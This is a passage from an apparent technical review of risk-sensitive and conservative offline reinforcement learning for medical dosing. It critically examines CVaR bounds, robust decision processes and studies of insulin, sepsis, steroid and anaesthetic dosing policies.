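The bound also covers only the mean among the new patients, and their tail can be much worse. On the kidney ward, the CVaR of H at α = 0.1 is −100, because 30% of outcomes there are catastrophes, more than enough to fill the worst tenth. If probabilities may triple, a designer who wants to protect the worst tenth of new patients has to set α to a third of 0.1, or about 0.033. The CVaR of H at that level is −89, the same as its CVaR at 0.1 when catastrophes rise to 9%. With 1,000 records, the estimate then depends on the worst 33.

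No choice of α helps with an outcome that the records lack, which also limits the claim that O-RAAC handles shifts in distribution. Even if all 50 recorded patients on a dose did well, the dose could be lethal to patients who also take a drug that none of the 50 was taking.

### One budget for the whole course

The factor of 1/α applies to a course of treatment as a whole. Chow, Tamar and colleagues proved this in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), which also introduced the faulty decomposition described earlier. The proof doesn't use the decomposition, so the fault doesn't affect it.

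Let $\delta_t$ be the factor by which the probability of the patient's response at step $t$ changes. Static CVaR at level α is the worst mean return when, along every possible course,

$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\;\le\;\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

Chow and colleagues describe this as a budget, divided over the course of treatment, that prevents the worst from happening at every step. Their factors each depend only on the patient's latest two states, but Grand-Clément points out that the general result needs factors that can depend on the whole history. With factors limited to two states, CVaR is still a valid lower bound, but it may be more pessimistic than necessary.

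In the earlier two-day example, the best policy gives the strong dose only after a setback, which happens to 10% of patients, and its CVaR is −18.5. In the worst case the setback becomes certain, which uses up the entire budget, a factor of ten. The strong dose's chance of losing 30 points on day two therefore stays at 10%. If patients were certain to have the setback and also had a 20% chance of that loss, their mean return would be −22, below the CVaR bound.

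A lasting change in physiology is harder to cover because it uses some of the budget at every step. In the 24-hour example, a patient has a 10% chance of losing a point each hour. If a change multiplies that chance by the same factor every hour, the probability of a drop in all 24 hours is multiplied by that factor 24 times. The condition limits this total increase to a factor of 10. The 24th root of 10 is about 1.10, so the hourly chance can rise only from 10% to about 11%.

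That limit is very strict because it comes from a course with a probability of 10⁻²⁴. The static CVaR of the day is −5.2, and the mean return falls below that only when the hourly chance reaches about 22%, or about 14% for a full week of hourly decisions. A CVaR that covers a tenfold rise in the probability of a single catastrophe therefore covers slightly more than a doubling of a risk that lasts all day, and only about a 40% rise in one that lasts all week.

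Chow and colleagues also tested robustness in a simulation of a vehicle crossing a grid with 80 obstacles. They trained two policies on the same map, one for CVaR at α = 0.11 and a risk-neutral one for the mean. They then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability one half and ran each policy 400 times. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 runs and the CVaR policy in five. The cost of the CVaR policy's successful routes was only about 4% higher.

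This is a large gain for a small sacrifice, but the theorem doesn't explain it. Moving an obstacle can make a collision possible in a cell where its probability was zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The CVaR policy probably succeeded because it kept its distance from the obstacles, and none of them moved more than one cell. A dosing policy that keeps glucose well above the danger level may tolerate small errors for a similar reason, but that margin would not help against a drug interaction that nobody had recorded.

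### Fresh uncertainty at every step

*Robust decision processes* deal with lasting change more directly. For each state and dose, the designer specifies a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of plausible probabilities for the patient's response. The policy then maximises the mean return under the worst member of the set:

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[\,r+\gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

In this version, called *rectangular*, the worst case is chosen separately for each state and dose, so an ordinary Bellman equation works. Chow and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Takayuki Osogami that nested risk measures are equivalent to robust processes of this kind.

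The amount of caution depends on the size of the set and on how the worst cases may combine. The table shows the 24-hour example under several assumptions. Each figure, without its minus sign, is also the most harm a treatment could do to the patient and still be worth giving if it prevented all the drops.

| What may change | Worst mean return over 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.4 |
| Hourly risk rises to 15% in at most 6 hours | −2.7 |
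| Hourly risk rises to 15% in every hour | −3.6 |
| One factor of ten for the whole course (static CVaR) | −5.2 |
| A factor of ten in every hour (nested CVaR) | −24 |

Nested CVaR is extreme because it allows a factor of ten every hour, not because it uses a fresh set at every step. With a ceiling of 15%, a fresh set at every step is less pessimistic than static CVaR, and it covers a lasting rise to 15% by design.

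Rectangular sets are too cautious when the worst cases can't occur together. Suppose a patient spends 12 hours with lowish glucose and 12 with highish glucose. Slow insulin clearance raises the hourly risk to 15% in the low hours and reduces it to 5% in the high hours, and fast clearance does the opposite. Either way, the patient loses 2.4 points on average. A rectangular set also allows a combination no patient can have, slow clearance in the low hours and fast clearance in the high hours, which raises the worst-case average loss to 3.6 points.

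Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, make this objection in general terms and propose limiting the number of states in which the probabilities depart from their expected values. The second row of the table has such a limit, which suits isolated events such as a missed meal. But failing kidneys alter the response to insulin in every hour, so a six-hour limit would be wrong for the patients who most need protection.

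One method of solving problems with such limits is also hard to apply in practice. Grand-Clément explains that it requires the policy to observe, after each decision, both the patient's next state and the probabilities that applied. Clinicians can see that a patient's glucose fell, but not whether the chance of a fall was 10% or 15%.

An *r-rectangular* set, in which a few shared factors drive the responses in many states, matches kidney failure better. Insulin clearance could be one such factor. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) reports tests in which these sets gave less pessimistic worst cases than sets that treated each state separately, and the resulting policies performed about equally well when nothing changed. But the designer has to know which factors the states share. Chow and colleagues note that if the set has no structure, finding the best robust policy is computationally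 intractable in general.

Robust sets can also include outcomes that the records lack. For the dose with 50 good records, a designer could allow 5% of the probability to move to an outcome of −100, which lowers the worst mean from 10 to 4.5. The same allowance lowers dose L's worst mean from 5.4 to 0.1, so the untested dose still ranks first. The allowance has to be larger for doses with less evidence, and the records can't determine how much larger it should be for a hospital they don't cover.

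### An artificial pancreas for each patient

One way to handle differences between patients is to train a separate policy for each. Deng and colleagues did this for six people with type 1 diabetes, using seven weeks of data from glucose monitors, insulin pumps, meal reports and heart-rate sensors. For each person, they fitted a mathematical model of how glucose responds to insulin, food and exercise, with parameters that could vary over time. They then trained policies with two offline algorithms, BCQ and TD3+BC, and ran each policy on the same person's model with the recorded meals and exercise.

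Both algorithms increased the time that glucose stayed between 80 and 180 mg/dL in all six people, although the policies' only inputs were the last five hourly glucose levels, with no advance information about meals or exercise.

The study never tests one patient's policy on another, so it provides no direct evidence about transfer, but its estimates suggest how much patients differ. Two participants had similar insulin doses and carbohydrate intake, but the estimated rate at which insulin left the blood was almost twice as high in one of them. In the fitted equations, doubling that rate alone would halve the steady level of insulin in the blood. The same participant also had almost double the estimated rate at which insulin reached the compartment where it acts, which would offset much of the difference, so it is unclear how badly one person's policy would have treated the other. Running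 each policy on the other person's model would have given an estimate.

The parameters also changed within a single month. In the participant who had an episode of low glucose after exercise, the estimated effect of exercise on insulin removal jumped soon afterwards. A policy trained on that person's records could therefore become outdated within weeks. However, these estimates are indirect, because the algorithm inferred a dozen changing parameters mainly from glucose readings. The researchers also assumed that everyone weighed 60 kg because the dataset doesn't include body weight.

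The results provide little evidence about whether the policies protect patients from the worst outcomes. Low glucose occurred mostly in one participant, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is stronger for preventing high glucose. The reward gives −10 to any reading outside the safe range, so a harmless 185 mg/dL scores the same as a dangerous 35. A CVaR computed from this reward would count hours outside the range regardless of how dangerous they were. The evaluation also favoured the policies, because the researchers kept each policy's best training episode and tested the policies on the model of the patient whose records had supplied the training data.

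### A steroid policy in a second database

In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between hospitals. They trained a policy with Conservative Q-learning on 3,070 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, then applied it unchanged to 372 patients from eICU, a database that pools records from many American hospitals. The policy used 17 features to choose a daily dose of glucocorticoids (steroids that reduce inflammation) from ten levels for up to seven days. The main reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death.

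The eICU patients had a higher median organ-failure score than the MIMIC-IV patients (9 against 6), but a smaller share of them died (32.3% against 38.6%). Their median age was three years lower, which may explain part of this. Their care may also have been better, or the score may not have meant the same thing in both databases.

| | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated return, learned policy | 1.94 | 1.82 |
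| Estimated return, clinicians | 1.84 | 1.71 |
| Steroids on day one, learned policy | 55.4% | 21.5% |
| Steroids on day one, clinicians | 62.8% | 46.5% |

The policy's estimated advantage over the clinicians was similar in the two databases, 0.10 in the first and 0.11 in the second, but these estimates are weak evidence that it helps patients in either one until someone explains why the reported returns don't fit the reward. With 38.6% mortality, the clinicians' average return in MIMIC-IV should be about 0.23, but the reported average is 1.84. The researchers also tried a reward with small daily terms for improvement, worth at most 0.15 a day. Even the maximum on all seven days would bring the average to only about 1.3.

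The steroid rates are more informative. In MIMIC-IV, the policy treated 7 percentage points fewer patients on day one than the clinicians did. In eICU, the difference was 25 points. Conservative Q-learning kept the policy fairly close to usual care in the hospital that supplied the records, but not in eICU. Anyone who relies on this closeness as a safeguard should measure it again at each new hospital.

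The policy's preference for fewer steroids also comes from a sample that excluded patients with no record of a glucocorticoid, so the study can't show what happens to people who never receive one.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two sets of patient states on a two-dimensional plot and found that they largely overlapped. They rightly caution that this doesn't establish that the policy can transfer. The plot compares the patients' conditions, whereas a dynamics shift is a change in how patients in the same condition respond to a dose.

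They didn't compute CVaR. Mortality was above 30% in both databases, so with their survival reward, the worst 10% of outcomes would all have been deaths and CVaR at α = 0.1 would have been uninformative.

### Adjusting caution after deployment

If nobody can predict how the new patients will differ, a hospital could watch the results and adjust. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, give a method for this but don't apply it to medicine. In a dosing version, the controller would have one adjustable setting, such as how far the policy may depart from the usual dose, and a higher setting would allow more risk.

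After each patient, the controller observes a loss between 0 (best) and 1 (worst) and computes a charge from the threshold formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\text{charge}=c+\frac{1}{\alpha}\max(\text{loss}-c,\,0)$$

Here $c$ is a running threshold, which the method also updates. The setting goes down when the charge is above the target and up when it is below. Suppose α = 0.1, the target is 0.2, $c$ is 0.1 and each adjustment is 0.05 times the difference. A patient with no loss produces a charge of 0.1 and raises the setting by 0.005. A patient with a loss of 0.5 produces a charge of 4.1 and lowers it by 0.195. While $c$ stays the same, it takes 39 patients without a loss to undo that decrease.

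Chen and colleagues prove that after $T$ patients, the CVaR of all the losses so far exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. The proof makes no assumption about how the losses arise, so the bound holds whether patients change gradually, suddenly or in response to the controller's own decisions. This is a much stronger guarantee than a fixed factor of 1/α can provide.

The constant is large, however. With the numbers above and a starting setting of 0.5, the theorems' bound on CVaR exceeds the largest possible loss, and so is uninformative, until the controller has treated more than 2,000 patients. After 12,209 patients, the number in the insulin dataset, the bound is about 0.5, against a target of 0.2. It falls to 0.3 only after roughly 100,000 patients. These are worst-case figures, and the experiments came close to their targets much sooner.

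In one experiment, the method filtered toxic responses from a language model while the researchers made the responses steadily worse. In the other, it divided money between shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. The method kept CVaR near the target in both experiments, though CVaR rose modestly during financial crises in the second.

The guarantee also applies to the whole sequence of patients, not to each kind of patient separately. If 5% of patients have failing kidneys and a loss of 0.4 each, and the rest have a loss of zero, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.2. That meets the target, so the controller makes no adjustment.

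The method's assumptions about feedback only partly fit bedside care. The controller needs each loss before it can make the next adjustment. That is realistic for a glucose reading an hour later, but the sedation study described earlier counted deaths up to 30 days after discharge, and a busy unit would treat many more patients before those losses were known. However, the method requires only the loss that occurred, not what the loss would have been under another dose.

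The proof also requires a setting that always produces the smallest possible loss. A language model can decline to answer, which counts as zero toxicity. Medicine rarely has an equivalent, since withholding insulin leads to high glucose and withholding vasopressors can kill. Some patients do badly even on the clinicians' usual dose, which is the natural fallback. Defining the loss as harm beyond usual care would meet the requirement in theory, but nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the usual dose.

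Insulin pumps come closest to meeting the conditions. A monitor that reports every five minutes gives about 100,000 readings a year, so a controller could in principle adjust to one person. If the loss counted only low glucose, stopping the pump would eventually bring the loss to zero. But insulin already in the body keeps acting for hours, so glucose can keep falling after the controller stops the pump.

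## What studies of actual dosing problems have found

### CVaR in a diabetes simulator

Researchers used the HIV simulator described earlier to compare offline methods on thousands of simulated courses of treatment. An older study of insulin dosing, *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019), trained policies to maximise CVaR at α = 0.25, but its algorithm learned by trial and error in a simulator of type 1 diabetes instead of from records. The simulator is an open-source version of one that American regulators accept in place of some pre-clinical trials. A simulated patient eats five meals, and after each one the policy chooses one of six insulin doses. Random noise changes the size of each dose and delays the injection.

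The method is optimistic about doses it has rarely tried, whereas a conservative penalty would lower their estimated value. It keeps a distribution of returns for each state and dose. Before comparing doses, it moves a probability of $c/\sqrt{n}$ from the worst outcomes to the best possible return, where $n$ is the number of times it has tried the dose in that state and $c$ is a constant.

In the earlier example, dose H causes catastrophes in 3% of patients. Suppose $c$ = 0.2 and the best possible return is +10. The true CVaR of H at α = 0.25 is −3.2. After 100 trials, the algorithm ignores two of the three percentage points of catastrophes and scores H at 5.6. If the algorithm has already tried dose L many times, L scores about 3.6, so the algorithm tries H again. After 10,000 trials, the score of H has fallen to −2.3, and the algorithm chooses L.

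Keramati and colleagues' method is a sensible way to learn quickly when someone can keep trying doses, but with fixed records it would favour the doses with the least evidence. They say it suits problems in which some outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

The researchers tuned the method on one simulated adult and tested it on three others. The comparison algorithm had the same CVaR objective but explored by occasionally choosing a dose at random. The table gives the share of episodes during learning in which the patient had severely low or high glucose, averaged over ten runs.

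| Simulated patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Optimism reduced the number of bad episodes because the algorithm reached a good policy sooner. The experiment didn't test whether a CVaR objective makes insulin dosing safer than maximising the mean does, because both algorithms maximised CVaR. Keramati and colleagues left out algorithms that maximise the mean because these pursue a different goal, but comparing against them would have been more useful for dosing.

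The reward also limits what CVaR could achieve here. It penalises the squared distance from 6 mmol/L (108 mg/dL) and doubles the penalty for readings below that level. A dangerous reading of 54 mg/dL therefore receives about the same penalty as a reading of 185. A patient could fall in the worst quarter of outcomes because their glucose was slightly too high for a long time, even if it was never low.

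### Conservative learning in simulated sepsis and low blood pressure

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) tested conservative value learning without CVaR in *MedGym*, a set of simulated patients for comparing treatment algorithms. For each patient, they trained a separate network on that patient's records. The network combines simplified equations of physiology with a learned correction. The sepsis patients' records come from MIMIC-III.

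One study compared deep Q-learning (DQN), which has no penalty for unfamiliar doses, with Guarded CQL, which combines Conservative Q-learning with extra caution about poorly supported states and doses, much as OGSRL's guardian does. Each algorithm learned three kinds of policy from fixed data: a single policy for everybody, one for each cluster of similar patients, and one for each individual. The researchers tested the policies on ten simulated patients whose data had not been used to train the shared and cluster policies. They counted lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen, as safe below 4 mmol/L.

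| Policy | Organ-failure score at 96 hours | Time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that generated the data | 5.16 | 100.0% |
| DQN, one for everybody | 9.34 | 78.8% |
| DQN, by cluster | 7.74 | 89.1% |
| DQN, individual | 7.81 | 83.7% |
| Guarded CQL, one for everybody | 7.06 | 89.6% |
| Guarded CQL, by cluster | 7.00 | 89.7% |
| Guarded CQL, individual | 5.82 | 99.9% |

With a single policy for all patients, the conservative method had both the lower organ-failure score and the safer lactate levels. But the data favoured it, because they came from policies that another algorithm had trained by trial and error on each simulated patient, and those policies did better than any offline policy. Staying close to the recorded doses works well when the doses are that good, but hospital records contain more mistakes.

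This comparison excludes plain CQL, whose figures Wang and colleagues put in an appendix and mention in the main text as an exception to the general pattern. Its cluster policies did worse than its single shared policy, although one would expect their performance to fall between that of the shared and individual policies. Wang and colleagues conclude that data from more similar patients don't guarantee a better offline policy, and that the benefit depends on how well an algorithm handles the gap between recorded and recommended doses.

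The averages in the table obscure differences between patients. For the single Guarded CQL policy, the time with safe lactate has a standard deviation of 21.9 percentage points across the ten patients. A spread this wide could arise if eight patients were safe throughout and two spent about half their time above the limit. The paper gives no worst-patient figures, so other patterns are possible, but the spread is too wide for every patient to have been near 90%.

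The same problem is clearer in a second simulator, of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The target for mean arterial pressure was 65 to 80 mmHg. Under the single Guarded CQL policy, patients averaged 77.6 mmHg, which is within the target, but their pressure was below 65 for 35% of the time. High readings in some patients cancelled out low readings in others. Under individual policies, patients averaged 70.5 mmHg and were below 65 for 14% of the time. It would have been useful for the benchmark to include a CVaR for each policy, since the simulator can generate as many treatment courses as needed.

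### Medical dead-ends

Among studies of hospital records, the system that most directly combines a distributional critic, Conservative Q-learning and CVaR is a sepsis warning system, which flags patients in danger but doesn't choose doses. It builds on the idea of a *medical dead-end*, which Mehdi Fatemi and colleagues introduced in 2021. A dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does, though death may still be hours or days away.

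If dead-ends exist, a treatment policy should above all avoid them. Fatemi and colleagues proposed that if a treatment leads to death or a dead-end with probability at least λ (unrelated to the weight on the tail), a policy may choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. This rule is strict for treatments that are nearly always fatal and lenient for the rest. For example, a policy could still give 70% of patients a treatment with a 30% chance of leading to a dead-end.

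Nobody can observe a dead-end directly, so Dead-end Discovery (DeD) learns two value functions from the records. The first uses a reward of −1 for death, and the second uses a reward of +1 for survival. All other rewards are 0, and neither function uses discounting. If the estimates are exact, the first value, $Q_D$, is minus the probability that the patient dies after a given treatment, assuming the best possible care from then on. The second, $Q_R$, is the probability that the patient survives under the same conditions.

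A dead-end has $Q_D$ = −1 because even the best care fails. The probability of death after a treatment is therefore at least the probability that the treatment leads directly to death or to a dead-end, so a policy that chooses each treatment with probability at most $1+Q_D$ obeys the rule.

DeD flags a treatment when $Q_D$ is at or below −0.15 and $Q_R$ is at or below 0.85. Each threshold corresponds to a 15% risk of death. DeD flags the patient's *state* when the median value over all the available treatments crosses both thresholds. At least half the treatments then look dangerous, and the problem probably lies more in the patient's condition than in any one choice.

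### Adding quantiles, conservatism and CVaR

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argued that DeD is too optimistic because it judges each treatment by its average value. Their version, DistDeD, replaces DeD's two value functions with distributional critics trained with a CQL penalty. After training, it computes each treatment's CVaR from 1,000 values drawn from the learned distribution and compares that, instead of the average, with the thresholds.

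CVaR therefore doesn't affect what the networks learn. Killian and colleagues chose this design because an offline algorithm can't collect new data to recover from a poor choice made in training. The design also lets a hospital change α later without retraining the networks.

CVaR is never higher than the mean, so DistDeD still obeys Fatemi and colleagues' rule. That guarantee limits missed dangers but not false alarms, because any sufficiently pessimistic estimate would also obey the rule, including one that put every patient's risk of death at 100%.

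The records cover 6,188 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, of whom 836 (13.5%) died within 48 hours of their last recorded observation. Each patient's record spans 12 to 72 hours and contains, for each hour, 42 measurements and one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The researchers used 75% of the patients for training, 5% for tuning and 20% for testing. The test group included 167 deaths.

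The comparison used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is roughly the chance that a patient who died had a more alarming score than a patient who survived. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that separate the two groups perfectly give 1.

| | No CQL penalty | CQL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Distributional critic | 0.774 | 0.791 |

Either change alone raised the AUC by about 0.11, and the two together raised it by 0.13. The case for each is strong on its own, but the case for combining them is weaker. By a standard formula, an AUC of 0.79 from 167 deaths has a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the gain from adding the second change to the first. (All the methods used the same test patients, which makes a comparison between them somewhat more precise than that.)

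The paper also describes its distributional results inconsistently, as averages over 50 settings of α in a caption but as the best results over those settings in the text and appendix. If they are the best results on the test patients, they are slightly too favourable.

The abstract also claims a 20% increase in detection, but this figure matches a 19% relative improvement in AUC (0.791 versus 0.663), not a 20% increase in the number of dying patients the system finds.

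### Where the improvement comes from

CVaR itself can't be the reason for the better AUC if the estimates are accurate. If death is the only outcome that counts and a patient's risk of death is $p$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_D)=-\min\!\left(\frac{p}{\alpha},\,1\right)$$

where $Z_D$ is the return with a reward of −1 for death. AUC depends only on how patients rank. As explained earlier, CVaR ranks them as the mean does, apart from ties among risks above α, so it could leave the AUC unchanged or make it worse. If the AUC differed from one α to another for any other reason, the cause must have been errors in the learned distributions.

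By the same formula, DistDeD's threshold of −0.5 would flag a patient when $p$ reaches α/2 if its estimates were exact. At α = 0.3 that is a 15% risk of death, the same as DeD's threshold, so two accurate networks would flag the same patients. In fact DistDeD flagged 84% of the patients who died and DeD flagged 41%, so the difference must come from the networks.

The CQL penalty probably helps because a patient's risk is judged by the median value across treatments. A state has 25 possible treatments, and doctors are likely to use only a few of them for patients in any given condition. The median value then belongs to a treatment that similar patients seldom received, where an ordinary network's estimates have the least support. Badly overestimating a few treatments would barely change the median, but overestimating most of the unfamiliar ones would make a dying patient look safe. The penalty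 corrects this error by lowering those values. Killian and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they could by repeating the comparison with only the treatments that doctors commonly gave.

It is less clear why the distributional critic helps. It may be because learning many quantiles gives the network more information from each record than learning a single average. This would improve training even if nobody computed a CVaR.

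Performance fell substantially as Killian and colleagues made DistDeD more conservative by raising the penalty weight β from 0.1 to 0.4. Above 0.2, it did worse than the original DeD at every α. The weight that worked best in tuning was 0.035. They could detect this effect because the records show which patients died. A hospital tuning a *dosing* policy can't check its results this way, because its records don't include the outcomes of doses that patients weren't given.

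The researchers also retrained both methods on smaller samples. With only 10% of the training data, which would contain about 63 deaths, DistDeD had an AUC of 0.685, higher than DeD's 0.663 with all the data. This is encouraging for hospitals with few records. However, DistDeD's AUC was 0.706 with 25% of the data and still 0.702 with 75%, then rose to 0.791 with the full set. Such a large rise from adding the last quarter of the patients is hard to explain by sample size alone. The settings, which the researchers had chosen in 100 tuning trials, may have happened to suit the full dataset.

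### Survivors who set off the alarm

A warning system that flagged every patient would miss no deaths, so the table below gives the share of test patients whom each version flagged at any time during their stay. The third column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of flagged patients who died. Among all test patients, 13.5% died.

| Method | Flagged among patients who died | Flagged among survivors | Deaths among flagged patients | Risk that should trigger a flag |
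|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeD | 41% | 11% | 37% | 15% |
| DistDeD, α = 1 (the mean) | 58% | 16% | 36% | 50% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.3 | 84% | 46% | 22% | 15% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 17% | 5% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.05 | 95% | 80% | 16% | 2.5% |

At α = 0.1, a flagged patient has a 17% probability of death, compared with 13.5% for patients overall. In a unit with 100 such patients, the system would flag about 72, of whom 12 would die. Staff would probably start to ignore the flags.

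The study's clearest practical gain, and the best argument for DistDeD, came without CVaR. In the second row, DistDeD uses the plain mean of the learned distribution and identifies 58% of the deaths, compared with 41% for DeD. The proportion of deaths among flagged patients is nearly the same for both.

That row also suggests that the network overestimates risk. A flag at α = 1 should mean at least a 50% chance of death, but only 36% of the flagged patients died. Two parts of the training raise its risk estimates. Every training batch contains a guaranteed share of deaths, which makes death look more common than it is, and the CQL penalty lowers the values of rare treatments. The comparison is rough, because the flag depends on the median treatment and patients may have received a better one.

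Killian and colleagues report that DistDeD warned of danger 10 hours earlier than DeD on average, and up to 20 hours earlier depending on α. However, simply lowering the warning threshold also makes warnings earlier, and DistDeD's first flags came earlier by similar amounts in patients who survived. A fair test would set both methods to flag the same share of survivors and then compare the timing of their warnings.

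The same problem affects the demonstration of DistDeD in a toy world, where a simulated agent has to walk around a barrier without entering a zone that sweeps it to its death. DistDeD warned three steps earlier than DeD on average, but with α = 0.1 and a threshold of −0.5, it should react to a 5% risk, while DeD reacted only at 15%.

Flagging a patient who survived isn't always a mistake, since someone can be in serious danger and recover. A death also doesn't prove that the patient had reached a dead-end, because different treatment might have saved them. It's impossible to settle either question from the records, and Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments. They warn that nobody should use the system to deny a patient care. The name "dead-end" makes that warning important, because a doctor who believed that a patient had reached one might reasonably stop aggressive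 treatment. At α = 0.1, the system would have given that impression for 70% of the patients who survived.

### Insulin after cardiac surgery

In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) built GLUCOSE, a system that recommends an hourly insulin dose for the first day after heart surgery. It learns the distribution of outcomes instead of only the average. They trained it on 5,228 patients from MIMIC-IV, tested it on another 920, and then applied it to 649 patients from the multi-hospital eICU database.

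| | MIMIC-IV test patients | eICU patients |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated return, GLUCOSE | 0.00 | −0.63 |
| Estimated return, clinicians | −1.29 | −1.02 |
| Advantage of GLUCOSE | 1.29 | 0.39 |

The advantage shrank by 70% in the second database. Part of the reason is that the researchers trained 200 models and kept the one that did best on the MIMIC-IV test patients, which biases its score on those patients upwards. But sampling error of the size implied by their confidence interval would explain a bias of only about 0.1. Differences between the hospitals, or errors in the estimation method that the interval doesn't cover, probably account for more of the drop. The eICU figure is more believable, and it still favours GLUCOSE.

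GLUCOSE's dosing pattern looks appropriately cautious. Below 180 mg/dL, it recommended less insulin on average than clinicians gave, and above 200 mg/dL it recommended more. The largest disagreements came at around 140 mg/dL, the bottom of the recommended range for critically ill patients. In those cases, the MIMIC-IV clinicians gave an average of 5.9 units and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. The eICU figures were 6.7 and 1.6. Giving less insulin to patients already near the lower limit should reduce the risk of hypoglycaemia, unless the clinicians knew of a reason to expect their glucose to rise.

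Desman and colleagues also found that patients spent the most time between 70 and 180 mg/dL when clinicians' doses matched GLUCOSE's. This is weak evidence for the model, because patients with stable, normal glucose need little or no insulin. Clinicians and GLUCOSE will tend to agree on doses for these patients, who will also tend to stay in range.

The evaluation by clinicians is more unusual. Two experienced endocrinologists wrote hourly doses for 20 patients, ten from each database, after seeing the whole record, including what happened later. GLUCOSE used only the information available at each hour. Its doses differed from the endocrinologists' by an average of 0.90 units in MIMIC-IV, while the doses the patients had received differed by 1.97. In eICU the averages were 1.90 and 2.24. Six other clinicians, who also knew what happened later, did about as well as GLUCOSE. Two intensive care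 specialists, who didn't know which doses came from the model, then rated every dosing plan for safety, effectiveness and acceptability. They rated GLUCOSE's plans as good as or better than those of all the clinicians.

This is good evidence that the doses look sensible to experts, which few offline studies establish, but it provides little evidence about rare harm. About 7.5% of patients in the two databases had any reading below 70 mg/dL, so a typical group of 20 would include one or two of them. The average difference can also be small even if the dose in one hour is dangerous. For example, 23 hourly errors of half a unit and one of ten units average 0.9 units.

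### Making rare treatments less rare

Nambiar and colleagues applied Conservative Q-learning (CQL) to records of type 2 diabetes and sepsis, with the standard objective of maximising average return. They compared it with a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a form of Q-learning that reduces overestimation but has no penalty for unfamiliar treatments. They report that CQL's recommendations were closer to clinical practice than DDQN's and had better estimated outcomes than those of either DDQN or the clinicians. The advantage over DDQN remained when they applied medical safety rules to both methods' recommendations.

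Their main concern, though, was that CQL is too conservative for medicine. Doctors often give a second-best treatment because of time pressure, a patient's preferences or conflicting trial evidence. If such treatments outnumber the best ones in the records, CQL favours them because they are common.

Nambiar and colleagues address this by resampling the training data so that rare treatments appear more often and common ones less often. For a given treatment, they draw whole records at random, with replacement, from those that contain it, so its share of the data changes but the proportions of good and bad responses to it stay about the same. They report that CQL with resampling had substantially better estimated outcomes than CQL alone while remaining close to clinical practice.

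The earlier example of doses H and L illustrates the tradeoff. Clinicians gave H to 5% of patients, and CQL with β = 0.5 estimated its value at 2.2, against 5.64 for L. If resampling gives each dose half of the training data, the penalty disappears and the estimates return to the true means of 6.7 and 5.4. The policy then switches to H, which has a 3% rate of severe hypoglycaemia. If H were a safe new drug that CQL had wrongly withheld, the same resampling would correct the mistake.

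Resampling keeps the penalty on doses that nobody ever gave, since there are no records to copy. But it removes that protection from doses with only a few records. Catastrophic outcomes of these doses are the most likely to be missing from the data, and copying existing records can't add them.

The method also counts how often doctors gave a treatment overall, not how often they gave it to similar patients. The emergency drug in the earlier example would therefore gain extra weight even for patients in cardiac arrest, although the records already contain enough cases of doctors giving it to them.

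### Propofol and ketamine for older burn patients

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, trained a policy to set infusion rates of the anaesthetics propofol and ketamine for burn patients aged 65 or over. As safeguards, they combined Conservative Q-learning with fixed dose limits and let the system make no recommendation when it was uncertain. They did not use a CVaR objective. The main dataset has 614 episodes from MIMIC-IV and eICU.

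The fixed limits cap propofol at 100 micrograms per kilogram per minute and ketamine at 20, and restrict how fast either rate can change. If the policy recommends a dose beyond a limit, the software sets it to the limit.

| | Imitating clinicians | CQL without fixed limits | CQL with fixed limits and abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose-limit violations | – | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Actions classed as unsafe | 6.8% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
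| Time with blood pressure too low | 18.4% | 13.8% | 14.2% |
| Time with blood pressure in range | 62.3% | 69.4% | 71.8% |

The design guarantees the zero in the last column for any policy with the same software. The 4.2% is the informative number because it comes from a policy that had the full CQL penalty and still exceeded the limits. Yuan and colleagues' own comparison shows that the fixed limits eliminated the violations, although they credit the penalty. CQL without the limits also took more unsafe actions than a policy that imitated clinicians.

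This is expected, because the penalty depends on how rare a dose is rather than how dangerous it is. When doctors already agree on a maximum dose, writing it into the software is easier and more reliable than trusting an algorithm to infer it. However, a dose well below a fixed maximum can still be far too high for a particular patient.

The system withheld its recommendation at 7.3% of decisions, when its forecasts were vague, recent measurements were sparse or several value estimates disagreed. It then listed the missing tests that would help. Abstaining is an appealing way to handle uncertainty from missing data because it returns the decision to a clinician, whereas a method that only penalises uncertain doses must still recommend one, even when all the doses have little support in the data. But abstaining works only if the system can detect when its estimates are unreliable, and the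 robot experiments described earlier showed that networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer.

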